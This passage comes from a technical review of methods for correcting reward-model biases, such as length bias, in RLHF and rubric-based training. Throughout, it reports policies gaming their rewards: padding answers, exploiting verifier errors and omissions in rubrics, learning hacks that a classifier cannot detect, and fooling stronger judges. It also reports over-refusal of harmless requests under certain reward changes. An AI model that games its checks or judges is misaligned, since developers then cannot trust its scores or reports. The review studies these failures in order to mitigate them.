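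One was the calibration method from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), which fits a smooth curve that predicts reward from length across many prompts, then subtracts the prediction from each score. The other was the linear-probe method from *One Bias After Another*, which finds the direction that separates the reward model's internal representations of long and short responses to the same prompt, then removes that direction before the model computes its score.

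As intended, calibration reduced the absolute correlation between reward and length across all AlpacaEval responses from 0.316 to 0.037, averaged over the five reward models. But best-of-n only compares responses to the same prompt, and the results for those comparisons were different.

For example, suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words that both score 1, and another has answers of 300 and 400 words that both score 3. Length doesn't affect the score within either prompt, but a line fitted to all four answers rises by 0.8 points per 100 words. Subtracting that line from the scores brings the overall correlation between length and score to zero, but it also takes 0.8 points more from the longer answer to each prompt, so the shorter answer now always scores higher.

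The table shows the within-prompt correlations on AlpacaEval and, for each correction, the length-controlled win rate of responses chosen with it against those chosen without it.

| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, linear probe | Correlation, calibration | Win rate, linear probe | Win rate, calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
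| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

After calibration, all four newer reward models favored shorter responses within prompts, though three had previously favored longer ones. For three of the four, the correlation also moved further from zero. On GSM8K, calibration had the opposite effect, leaving all five reward models favoring longer responses. With the Allen Institute's model, the share of correct answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

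The linear probe did better. It moved the within-prompt correlation towards zero for all five reward models on AlpacaEval and raised the win rate for four of them. On GSM8K, it raised accuracy with the older DeBERTa model from 32.8% to 36.4% and changed it by at most 0.2 points with the others.

These results are evidence that correcting one feature can help after selection, but the comparison somewhat favors the probe. The probe learns from responses that share a prompt, and the experiment measured success on such responses too. Three of the experiment's five authors helped develop the probe. The experiment ran calibration at only one setting, without tuning it, although calibration's developers had reported gains of about 7 to 9.5 points in length-controlled win rate after DPO.

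Most of the effects are also small. Calibration's win rates are all within two points of 50%, and the length-controlled win rate still depends partly on length. In one study that Lamparth and colleagues cite, asking the same model for shorter or longer answers moved its score between 23% and 29%.

The Allen Institute's model slightly preferred shorter responses to begin with. Both corrections lowered its win rate, though the probe brought its correlation with length close to zero and calibration moved it further from zero. *One Bias After Another* had already found that some recent reward models overcorrect and penalize verbose answers. A designer who assumes that every reward model favors longer responses could apply a correction that isn't needed.

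### What the published corrections measured

Lamparth and colleagues then classified 30 published works on correcting reward biases. They looked for evidence that true reward had risen and that no other spurious feature had changed in the optimized policy's responses.

- Five works show true reward falling in at least one setting.
- Twelve show gains after optimization but don't report enough about other features to rule out substitution.
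- Thirteen don't isolate or measure the correction's effect on a policy's true reward.

None of the 30 works reports enough to certify success by the theorem's standard. This reflects what researchers measured more than how well the methods work. The standard is demanding, but none of the works even measured confidence in the optimized policy's responses, though a length correction is quite likely to affect it.

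The evidence against the five is uneven. For the calibration method and the linear probe, it comes from the best-of-64 experiment, where the linear probe failed with only one reward model. Another of the five, *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024), adds a length penalty to DPO. In one setting, the policy's win rate on summaries fell from about 56% to about 45%. Park and colleagues say the difference is not statistically significant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is. Each setting had only one training run.

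The survey also collects attempts to repeat earlier results on other policies. ODIN, the reward model with two heads, did well in its original tests. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with ODIN on different data and found no advantage. It won 28% of comparisons with an ordinary policy and lost 31%. However, they compared the policies after the same number of training steps, when the ODIN policy's answers were about a fifth shorter. The original tests compared policies that wrote answers of similar length.

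*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) reports a worse result, with a length-controlled win rate of 12.2% for ODIN compared with 19.0% for the uncorrected reward model. But the ODIN policy also did worse than the model it started from, so the reproduction of the method may be faulty.

Some newer results are more encouraging. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) modifies GRPO to rescale rewards to account for length. Standard GRPO doubled the average answer of an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With rescaling, the average ended at 1,178 tokens, and the model's score on Arena-Hard, a test of chat quality, rose from 77.2 to 92.8. A judge's preference for long answers can't explain that gain, because the answers hardly grew. Controlling length therefore need not reduce overall quality, though these two measures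 can't show whether confidence or another feature changed.

### Features linked to length

Lamparth and colleagues compared length and sycophancy in 14,375 answers by eight language models to look for a link that could cause substitution. The models were answering posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers used only posts where Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault, so endorsing the poster's behaviour was probably flattery.

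An AI judge labelled each answer as endorsing the poster or not. After controlling for the model and the post, endorsing answers were 124.5 characters (roughly 20 words) shorter, with a 95% interval from 108.9 to 140.0. The researchers found no reliable link between length and the models' separate one-word verdicts.

If this link also holds for a policy's reference model, a length penalty should make the policy endorse users more often. The GRPO experiment found no significant change in sycophancy, but it tested whether the policy gave in to pushback, which is a different behaviour. The link is also observational and can be reversed. *Adversarial Reward Auditing* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that policies trained to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy became worse on both, so a length penalty might reduce sycophancy in that setting. The direction of the penalty's effect has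 to be measured for each policy and type of prompt.

Refusals deserve the same attention because they are usually short. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reweighted the comparisons used to train a reward model, to reduce the model's reliance on style, and then retrained it. Accuracy on one set of safety comparisons fell by 44 points. The researchers traced the drop to giving less weight to pairs in which people preferred a long, helpful answer to a short refusal. They did not train a policy on the retrained reward model, but such a policy might well refuse too many harmless requests.

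A similar shift can happen without a learned reward model. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), researchers penalized the reward hacks that a classifier could detect, and the policies ended up with a high rate of hacks it couldn't detect.

### Is there direct evidence on posterior regularization?

No published experiment appears to have trained a reward model with posterior regularization itself and then optimized a policy against it. None of the 30 works in the survey is described as doing this, so the evidence has to come from related methods.

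In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2024) balanced the training data by length, selecting comparisons so that longer responses won no more often than shorter ones. The labels then satisfied something close to a 50% expectation constraint, but the reward model's scores sometimes still rose with length. Refitting in posterior regularization carries the same risk. On one dataset, the correlation between the scores and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and the policy trained on the reward model won 44% of comparisons with an ordinary policy. On a second, the correlation fell from 0.55 to −0.09 and the policy won 57%. On a third, it fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy dropped to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

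Wang and colleagues' score-matching penalty is another related method. They trained policies with PPO, but Lamparth and colleagues note that the tests did not track other spurious features.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) comes closest to showing how a constraint on an average changes during optimization. The reward came from a critic, a network trained to predict whether a solution to a math problem is correct. The researchers corrected the critic's scores for length, then gave solutions above a cutoff a reward of 1 and the rest 0. They set the cutoff so that the share of solutions rewarded matched the share that were correct, which was 53.5% for the starting policy. They then kept the critic and the cutoff fixed and trained the policy without further labels.

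Early in training, the share of rewarded solutions was 0.5 to 1 percentage points above the share of correct ones. After 300 steps, the gap was 4.5 to 5.4 points. The critic's ability to rank solutions had not measurably changed, but the policy had moved towards solutions that the critic scored highly, and more of the wrong ones passed the cutoff. When the researchers used true labels for half of the training data, the gap ended at 1.3 points.

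The drift did little damage to accuracy. On problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, the policies trained without labels averaged 22.1% accuracy late in training, compared with 22.5% for a policy trained with every label. Training directly on the length-corrected score, with no cutoff, was less stable. In one such run, accuracy peaked at 29.2%, higher than in any run with full labels, then fell below those runs. In another, with a stronger length correction, the share of responses that finished within the token limit fell from 36% to 2%.

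## Do rules and rubrics written in words hold up better?

A program can check the length of an answer, but not its tact or medical judgement. For properties like these, a designer can state the constraint in ordinary language, such as "A refusal must not lecture the user", and have a language model check each response against it. The check can run on any response, however far training has moved the policy from the original data. But the result is still used as a reward, so the policy may learn to pass the check without doing what the designer meant.

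### Rule-based rewards

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, developed an early version at OpenAI to control when and how a chatbot refuses requests. They wanted to rely less on human comparisons, because a model can learn the wrong behavior from them when the annotators' instructions leave gaps. In one experiment, some annotators favored answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

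Their method starts with propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses" or "is judgmental". Rules then rank combinations of propositions. If the model should refuse a request, for example, a refusal without judgmental language ranks highest, a judgmental refusal ranks lower, and an answer that complies ranks lowest. A language model called the grader estimates the probability φᵢ that each proposition is true, and the total reward is

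R_total = R_helpful + Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ,

where R_helpful is a learned reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness.

To set the weights wᵢ, the researchers had a language model write four responses of known rank to each of about 6,700 prompts. They then minimized a hinge loss, averaged over pairs of responses:

max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better)).

The loss is zero once the better response leads by at least one point. Suppose the helpfulness model gives a compliant answer 3 points and a polite refusal 1 point, but the rules rank the refusal higher. A weight of 1.5 on "refuses" and −1.5 on "complies" lowers the compliant answer's total to 1.5 and raises the refusal's to 2.5, a lead of exactly one point.

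Each type of request has only about 20 weights, so fitting them takes minutes on a laptop. Policy training also uses the rules directly, so no reward network has to learn them from labels. Learning from labels had gone wrong earlier, when the first policy the researchers trained on human safety comparisons refused every safe request in their test set because the comparisons included too few low-ranked refusals. They corrected the data before running the comparison below, in which team members judged responses without knowing which model had written them.

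| Reward used in training | No disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | Harmonic mean (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| With human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The rules avoided most of the unnecessary refusals that the human data caused. Their lead over the helpfulness-only policy is within the margin of error in this table but much clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations. There, a moderation model found no disallowed content in 95.9% of responses from the policy trained with the rules, compared with 73.7% for the helpfulness-only policy.

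This was a fairly gentle test, since the policy saw each safety prompt only once in training. The ranking is also guaranteed only for responses like those used to fit the weights. In the example above, a compliant answer that earned 6 points for helpfulness would total 4.5 and outrank the refusal. The results also depend on the grader, whose accuracy on the propositions ranged from 44% for the smallest model tested to 94% for the largest. Policies trained with larger graders refused fewer safe requests.

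Later work had language models write the rules. Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, asked a reasoning model why the preferred response was better in each of 256 comparisons, extracted rules from its reasoning and merged the duplicates. During training, a smaller model checked each response against the rules, and the share of rules the response met was added to a learned reward. The resulting policy had a length-controlled win rate of 21.6% against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 16.8% for the best baseline.

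Much of that gain seems to come from one instruction the researchers wrote by hand, telling the checking model to count a rule as met only if the response was also concise. Without it, the length-controlled win rate was 16.5%, although the ordinary win rate rose from 18.6% to 21.6%. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used written rules only to label comparisons. For each pair of responses, it applied about five of 100 rules, chosen because the responses differed most on them. A reward model trained on those labels may not follow the rules on new responses.

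### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric is a list of written criteria for one prompt, each with a weight. Desirable properties have positive weights and undesirable ones have negative weights. A language model called the verifier sets gₖ to 1 if criterion k holds for the response and to 0 if it doesn't. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as

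R(x, y) = [Σ wₖgₖ (over positive weights) + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) (over negative weights)] / Σ |wₖ|.

For a question about a toddler's fever, the criteria might be "lists the signs that need urgent care" (weight 5), "explains how to take a temperature" (3) and "recommends aspirin" (−2). An answer that lists the urgent signs, doesn't explain how to take a temperature and doesn't recommend aspirin scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

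The verifier checks a rubric on every response, including those the policy writes at the end of training, while an expectation constraint covers only an average. But a rubric has only weights and lacks the bound that an expectation constraint requires the model to meet. An answer that omits the urgent signs but satisfies the other two criteria still scores 0.5. Each criterion therefore acts like a penalty with a fixed multiplier, and the policy can offset failing one by satisfying others.

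### When the verifier is wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues tested how well rubric rewards hold up during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. The verifier was either GPT-4o-mini (weak) or GPT-OSS-120B (strong). Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as a reference panel and were not used in training.

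Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the verifier had just begun to count as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. The agreement figures in the table cover all criteria and were measured on the untrained model's responses, so they aren't directly comparable with the last column.

| Verifier | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
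|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 83% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Weak | Science | 76% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, about two thirds of the new credit the weak verifier gave in medicine was wrong by the panel's standard, even though its 83% agreement before training might have seemed acceptable to a developer. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, this share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

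The share could rise partly because the policy runs out of real improvements, which leaves errors as a larger fraction of the new credits. But the panel's own scores levelled off while the weak verifier's kept rising, and the policy got worse on an outside test, HealthBench, which is a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The HealthBench score of the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of what it had gained. With the strong verifier, the score rose to 0.319 by step 350 and stayed close to that level.

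The researchers sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds:

- **Partly met criteria (36.0%).** The criterion requires several things, such as a dose and a duration, and the response provides only some of them.
- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The response never makes the required statement, but the verifier infers it from context.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The response mentions a related idea or the same general topic, and the verifier accepts it as the specific claim.

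The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind of error were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. So the policy produced more errors of the existing kinds without developing new ones.

The main weakness of the evidence is that the reference is a panel of language models. On separate data labelled by medical and science experts, the panel's unanimous verdicts agreed with the experts fairly well, scoring about 80 out of 100 on a measure that weights passes and failures equally. Another weakness is that each configuration was trained only once.

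Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge known biases and watched whether the policy would exploit them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, reports that when researchers injected eight biases into a judge, policies learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps. Policies took longer to find biases that were less entangled with the task. A short training run without visible exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is safe.

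Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't require stronger judges. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample responses, and measure how much less likely those responses are when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks while the policy is learning to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the training reward kept rising almost to the end. The policies still had much to learn, since even the untrained model met about 75% of the medical rubric's criteria by weight when the rubric was in its prompt, far more than any trained policy met without it.

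### When the rubric leaves something out

A perfect verifier would solve only part of the problem, because some failures can be corrected only by changing the rubric. Suppose one criterion in the fever example says "tells the parent to call a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days". If the verifier accepts an answer that says only "see a doctor if you are worried", it makes a mistake that a better verifier could avoid. But if another answer gives the three-day advice correctly and also recommends a dangerous dose of medicine, and no criterion mentions doses, the answer gets full credit even though the verifier has made no mistake.

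Mahmoud and colleagues separated the two problems by having a panel of three models compare the trained and untrained models' answers with and without the rubric. For the medical policy trained with the strong verifier, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it.

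On seven-point scales, the judges without the rubric rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. Its answers were 2.8 times as long as before training, and 4.1 times as long with the weak verifier, although the rubrics contained no explicit reward for length.

This is probably because rubrics mostly list things to include. In the training rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was on criteria requiring something to be present (presence criteria), and only 8.6% was on criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content (absence criteria). Training raised the share of presence criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The researchers acknowledge that this is a correlation and that they did not test the explanation by changing the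 balance of criteria.

The judges without a rubric were told to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. That standard is reasonable but favors the untrained model, and different instructions might have produced a smaller majority. However, the rise in HealthBench scores under the strong verifier is not good evidence that overall quality improved, because HealthBench also puts 76% of its weight on things to include and so partly shares the blind spot.

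*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal with other models. Two judges working without a rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of pairs. But both judges preferred the trained model in writing and dialogue, and in science one chose the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%.

An audit in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) also found that missing penalties were the most common flaw, affecting about a third of the exploited rubrics. In one example, the task was to assign diagnosis codes to a medical case. The answer that exploited the rubric listed an external-cause code as the main diagnosis, which the coding rules forbid. It still met all four criteria because the rubric required only that the code appear somewhere.

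### Easy criteria can pay for hard ones

Even a complete rubric can reward bad answers if the policy can make up for failing an important criterion by meeting several easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, no more than paraphrasing changed it.

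Training under those incentives raised a four-billion-parameter policy's score on the detailed HealthBench criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria, about whether the answer got the main decision right for that patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Cutting the answers' length by 42% did not restore the lost points, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. Fine-tuning on the same rubric data without reinforcement learning improved the model, which suggests that the damage comes from optimizing the reward.

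The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if every criterion in it holds. Suppose a group contains an easy and a hard criterion, each with weight 1, and the policy meets the hard one 10% of the time. Learning to meet the easy one every time would add 1 point in an ordinary sum, but it adds only 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 in the group, because the group's weight of 2 counts only when both hold. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit.

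Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost score on the physicians' criteria. The full method scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria and 35.0 on the detailed criteria. Both scores are better than those from ordinary rubric training, but the first is still far below the untrained model's 54.1 on the physicians' criteria. Grouping may also make checking harder, because the verifier gives one verdict for each group, and the most common error Mahmoud and colleagues found was accepting a partly met requirement.

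In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) address omissions by scoring the whole answer. Their method, FORK, splits the answer into sentences and checks whether each one is factually correct and helps to meet some criterion. The share of sentences that pass is the answer's precision, and the weighted share of criteria met is its recall. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of the two. With equal weights, an answer that covers 90% of the rubric but in which only 30% of sentences pass scores 0.45.

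With the ordinary rubric reward, the trained policy's medical answers won 10.6% of comparisons with the untrained model's. With FORK they won 68.0%, and on HealthBench prompts the win rate rose from 22.1% to 74.1%. This is the largest reported recovery from the problem of missing penalties. The judges were given the same instructions as in Mahmoud and colleagues' work, which stress the qualities that FORK trains for. However, Ryu and colleagues report that judges still preferred the new policy under other instructions. FORK counts a useful warning as unnecessary if no criterion mentions it, so a policy may learn to leave such warnings out.

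### Dropping criteria at random

Three other remedies from August to October 2026 change the rubric itself. The simplest, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. It scores all the sampled responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The idea is that a shortcut is harder to learn if the criterion it exploits is often missing.

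The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, score answers to prompts from other datasets. The table shows average scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

| Policy size | HealthBench-Hard, all criteria | HealthBench-Hard, half dropped | ResearchQA, all criteria | ResearchQA, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |
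| 4 billion | 23.2 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

Dropout helped in five of the six comparisons, but it mostly slowed the decline rather than preventing it. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, the largest model's score peaked near step 200 and then fell by 21.5 points with the full rubric. With dropout, it still fell by 18.0 points at the 30% rate and 16.4 at the 50% rate. The peaks were similar, at 67.5 with the full rubric and 69.8 with half the criteria dropped. A developer who could stop full-rubric training at its peak would therefore do better than one who used dropout and kept training.

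The limited effect makes mathematical sense. If each criterion has the same chance of being dropped, dropout reduces every criterion's average influence on the policy by the same proportion, so the best policy for the average reward doesn't change. Dropout only adds noise, and it adds the most when a response's advantage depends on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains the gains. They ran each setting once, though the advantage persisted when they extended training to two passes over the data.

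Near-duplicate criteria make dropout less effective. If three criteria reward the same shortcut and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises that to 50%, and it improved results for every model size. But dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, and a method that gave more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses did worse still. Dropout also can't add criteria missing from the rubric.

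### Adapting the rubric during training

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, first tested whether verifiers check for the content a criterion requires. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted everything that satisfied it, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of them, and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. In one case, the criterion required asking for the patient's location, and the verifier accepted a response that only noted that guidelines differ between regions.

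In MetaRubric, the verifier gives each criterion separate scores for whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports that content. Only the lowest of the three scores counts. After each stage of training, the method gives more weight to types of criteria that the policy fails more often than average, and rewrites vague descriptions. It accepts a rewrite only if the verifier then agrees better with a panel of judges on other responses and a separate review finds that the requirement is still the same. This review is meant to keep the rubric from drifting towards whatever the policy already does.

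With MetaRubric, the three models tested were 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 points more accurate on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research with known answers, than with GRPO and a fixed rubric. Other reinforcement learning algorithms achieved most of that improvement without an adaptive rubric. MetaRubric beat the best of them by 1.8, 0.2 and 1.2 points. Each configuration was run only once, so differences of that size could be due to chance.

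Fan and Yoon also trained a new four-billion-parameter policy on the final rubric alone. On HealthBench-Hard, its accuracy score rose from 8.83 to only 9.04, while the full method reached 13.02, so the final rubric reproduced 5.0% of the gain. On a dental imaging test, it reproduced 20.7%. Ordinary training on the original rubric did better on both. The final wording and weights apparently suited the policy at the end of training and were less useful for one just starting, so a rubric that worked in one training run is not necessarily a better rubric for the next policy.

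*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) applies a related method to learned reward models. A language model compares the policy's responses with their reward-model scores, looks for flaws that the higher-scoring responses share, such as padding or formulaic openings, and writes each flaw as a negative criterion. The method then uses these criteria, which depend on the policy's own behaviour, to correct the learned score.

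### Repairing the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe RubricArmor, a method that tries to find the gaps in a rubric before a policy does. A language model writes a deliberately bad answer that meets every criterion, and a separate judge confirms that the defect is serious. Another model then revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer agrees that the valid criteria remain. This process repeats for up to seven rounds. In a simple example about the capital of France, the bad answer correctly names Paris but places it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the city's name, so the revision adds a check on its location.

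The repaired rubrics identified the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets. The best earlier method scored 74.0%, and rubrics that a language model wrote directly from the prompt scored 70.1%. It was important that the attacker wrote the bad answer out in full. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects, and to 72.8% when the method used ordinary answers that met the rubric. The number of criteria per rubric rose only from 4.4 to 4.7 on one benchmark, so the gain came mostly from better wording.

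Policies trained on the repaired rubrics had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons, including every one that controlled for length or style. For the smallest policy, the length-controlled win rate was 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method and 18.2% for the directly written rubrics. The researchers call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking, which is fair because, unlike the Rubric Dropout experiments, theirs did not track whether a stronger judge's scores fell while the training reward rose. The repairs also cover only the exploits that the attacking model finds, and a policy trained for hundreds of steps may find others.

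### Compared with a learned reward

None of these experiments compares a policy trained on a rubric with one trained on a corrected reward model, under equal optimization pressure and with the same independent measure of quality. AUTORULE comes closest, training policies on a learned reward with and without added rules for two passes through the data. With the learned reward alone, the win rate on prompts like those in training began to fall after step 52. With the rules, it stayed high, but it also stayed high without rules when the training settings were chosen to control length. On a different set of prompts, the policy with rules finished about five points ahead. Wang and Xiong used only 128 examples for each of these tests, so a gap of that size could be chance.

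The evidence suggests that written rules and rubrics hold up somewhat better. They apply to each new response, and with a strong verifier, the share of new credits that were wrong did not grow during training, even though the policy changed a lot. They are also easier to repair, because a developer can see which criterion a bad answer passed. But they offer little protection against anything the designer left out. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, answers became 1.6 to 4.1 times as long, so moving from learned scores to written criteria doesn't remove the incentive to pad.

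Nearly all of these results also rely on other language models to judge which answers are good, and policies can learn to fool those judges too. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which training against judges that reason before scoring produced a policy that also fooled the stronger judge used to measure true quality. The policy reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark. For rubric training, tests with known answers, such as PubMedQA, are therefore better evidence than another judge's approval, although they cover only a small part of what rubrics are meant to teach.

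## What makes a constraint harder to exploit?

A constraint fails after optimization when the policy writes responses that the constraint never covered. The most direct remedy is to apply the constraint to those responses too.

### Correcting the reward on the policy's own outputs

The loop has four steps:

1. Train the policy for a while.
2. Sample fresh responses from it and measure the constrained quantity, such as how often long responses win.
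3. Recompute the multiplier and adjust the reward model until the constraint holds on the new sample.
4. Resume training.

In the earlier example with three kinds of answer, long answers averaged the same reward as short ones under the reference policy, but 0.70 points more after optimization at β = 1. Subtracting 0.70 from the reward of every long answer restores the constraint. If training continues at β = 0.5, the necessary correction grows to 1.52, and at β = 0.25 it grows to 1.79.

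The last correction also wrongly takes 1.79 points from ordinary long answers, which the reward model never overrated. Their share of responses falls from 45% under the reference policy to 0.03%, while the rare, overrated kind still makes up 9%. A new sample of 1,000 responses would probably contain no ordinary long answers, so we couldn't use it to detect that they had become undervalued.

In this example, the constraint works better when it is imposed separately on responses from the reference policy and the optimized policy. Ordinary answers make up 90% of long answers under the reference policy and 55% after optimization at β = 1. Because these proportions differ, the average score can be zero in both mixes only if it is zero for each kind of answer, so the reward model has to lower the scores of the overrated answers themselves. Each additional mix adds another equation that the scores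 must satisfy, but real answers come in far more kinds than a developer could separate this way.

The closest experiments update the reward model during policy training but declare no constraint. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, which gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computes as it processes a response. These change during training, so they contain information about how the policy has shifted. After each policy update, R2M trains the reward model on a pair of responses to each prompt, treating the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. It updates only the scoring layer and the module that processes the hidden states, so this training takes little compute.

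With GRPO on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, R2M raised the length-controlled win rate from 29.5% to 35.6%, and answers became 9% shorter. Updating the scoring layer without the hidden states raised it to 32.0%. On summarization, R2M raised the win rate from 75.2% to 81.0%, but updating only the scoring layer lowered it to 67.0%.

That drop points to a weakness in the loop, which takes its labels from the reward model's own scores. If the model overrates long answers, the top-scoring response will often be a long one, and the update will teach the same preference again. A declared constraint could add information that the scores lack, for example by projecting the labels before each update so that long responses win at most 60% of the pairs. Huang and colleagues did not test this.

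Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, go back to the original comparisons instead. They refit the reward model with each pair weighted by

π(chosen) · π(rejected) / (π₀(chosen) · π₀(rejected)),

where π is the current policy and π₀ the one that wrote the responses. Pairs that the current policy would be likely to write then count for more. In theory this corrects the shift, but the weights can become extreme. If a kind of answer rises from 5% of the output to 99%, only two or three of every 1,000 original pairs contain two such answers, and those few pairs carry 98% of the weight. The researchers therefore raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into about 1.01.

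Three rounds of training raised the win rate of a one-billion-parameter summarizer from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a larger reward model. Tuning β in ordinary PPO didn't match this. But much of the gain may come from a second change, measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison, ordinary PPO reached 59.6%, the new KL penalty alone 67.5%, and the full method 71.7%. Refitting more often made the results worse, perhaps because the network that PPO uses to predict rewards had to restart its training each time. Ackermann and colleagues note that their correction doesn't guarantee convergence to the best policy.

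Fresh labels avoid both self-labelling and extreme weights, but training can still be unstable. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates reward-model and policy updates, using new choices from a simulated judge. It reports that earlier algorithms of this kind "tank" after some number of batches. A small change to the policy update prevented the collapse.

When a reward model is corrected repeatedly, the problem to be corrected can keep changing because each repair changes what the policy is optimizing. Wahi calls this co-adaptation and distinguishes it from a policy adapting to a fixed evaluator. Lamparth and colleagues warn that each unchecked round of correction can move a bias onto another feature, which the next round has to correct.

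The cycle of exploits and corrections can end if the list of features is complete and the policy's starting point and β stay fixed. Suppose two normally distributed features have a correlation of −0.5, and a designer alternately adjusts the reward for each to bring its average back to zero. Each pair of adjustments removes three quarters of the remaining error, but at a correlation of −0.9 it removes only 19%. A new base model, stronger optimization or an unlisted feature restarts the cycle.

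### Measuring more than the corrected feature

A developer who checks only length can't tell whether a round of correction has moved the bias elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues recommend that anyone claiming to have removed a bias should:

- use the corrected reward model in best-of-n sampling or a short training run, then examine the policy's responses
- report the change in true reward and in other spurious features, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy
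- report the overall size of the scores before and after, since ranking tests can't detect a change in size
- repeat the test with at least two reference policies of different lineages, meaning models from different families.

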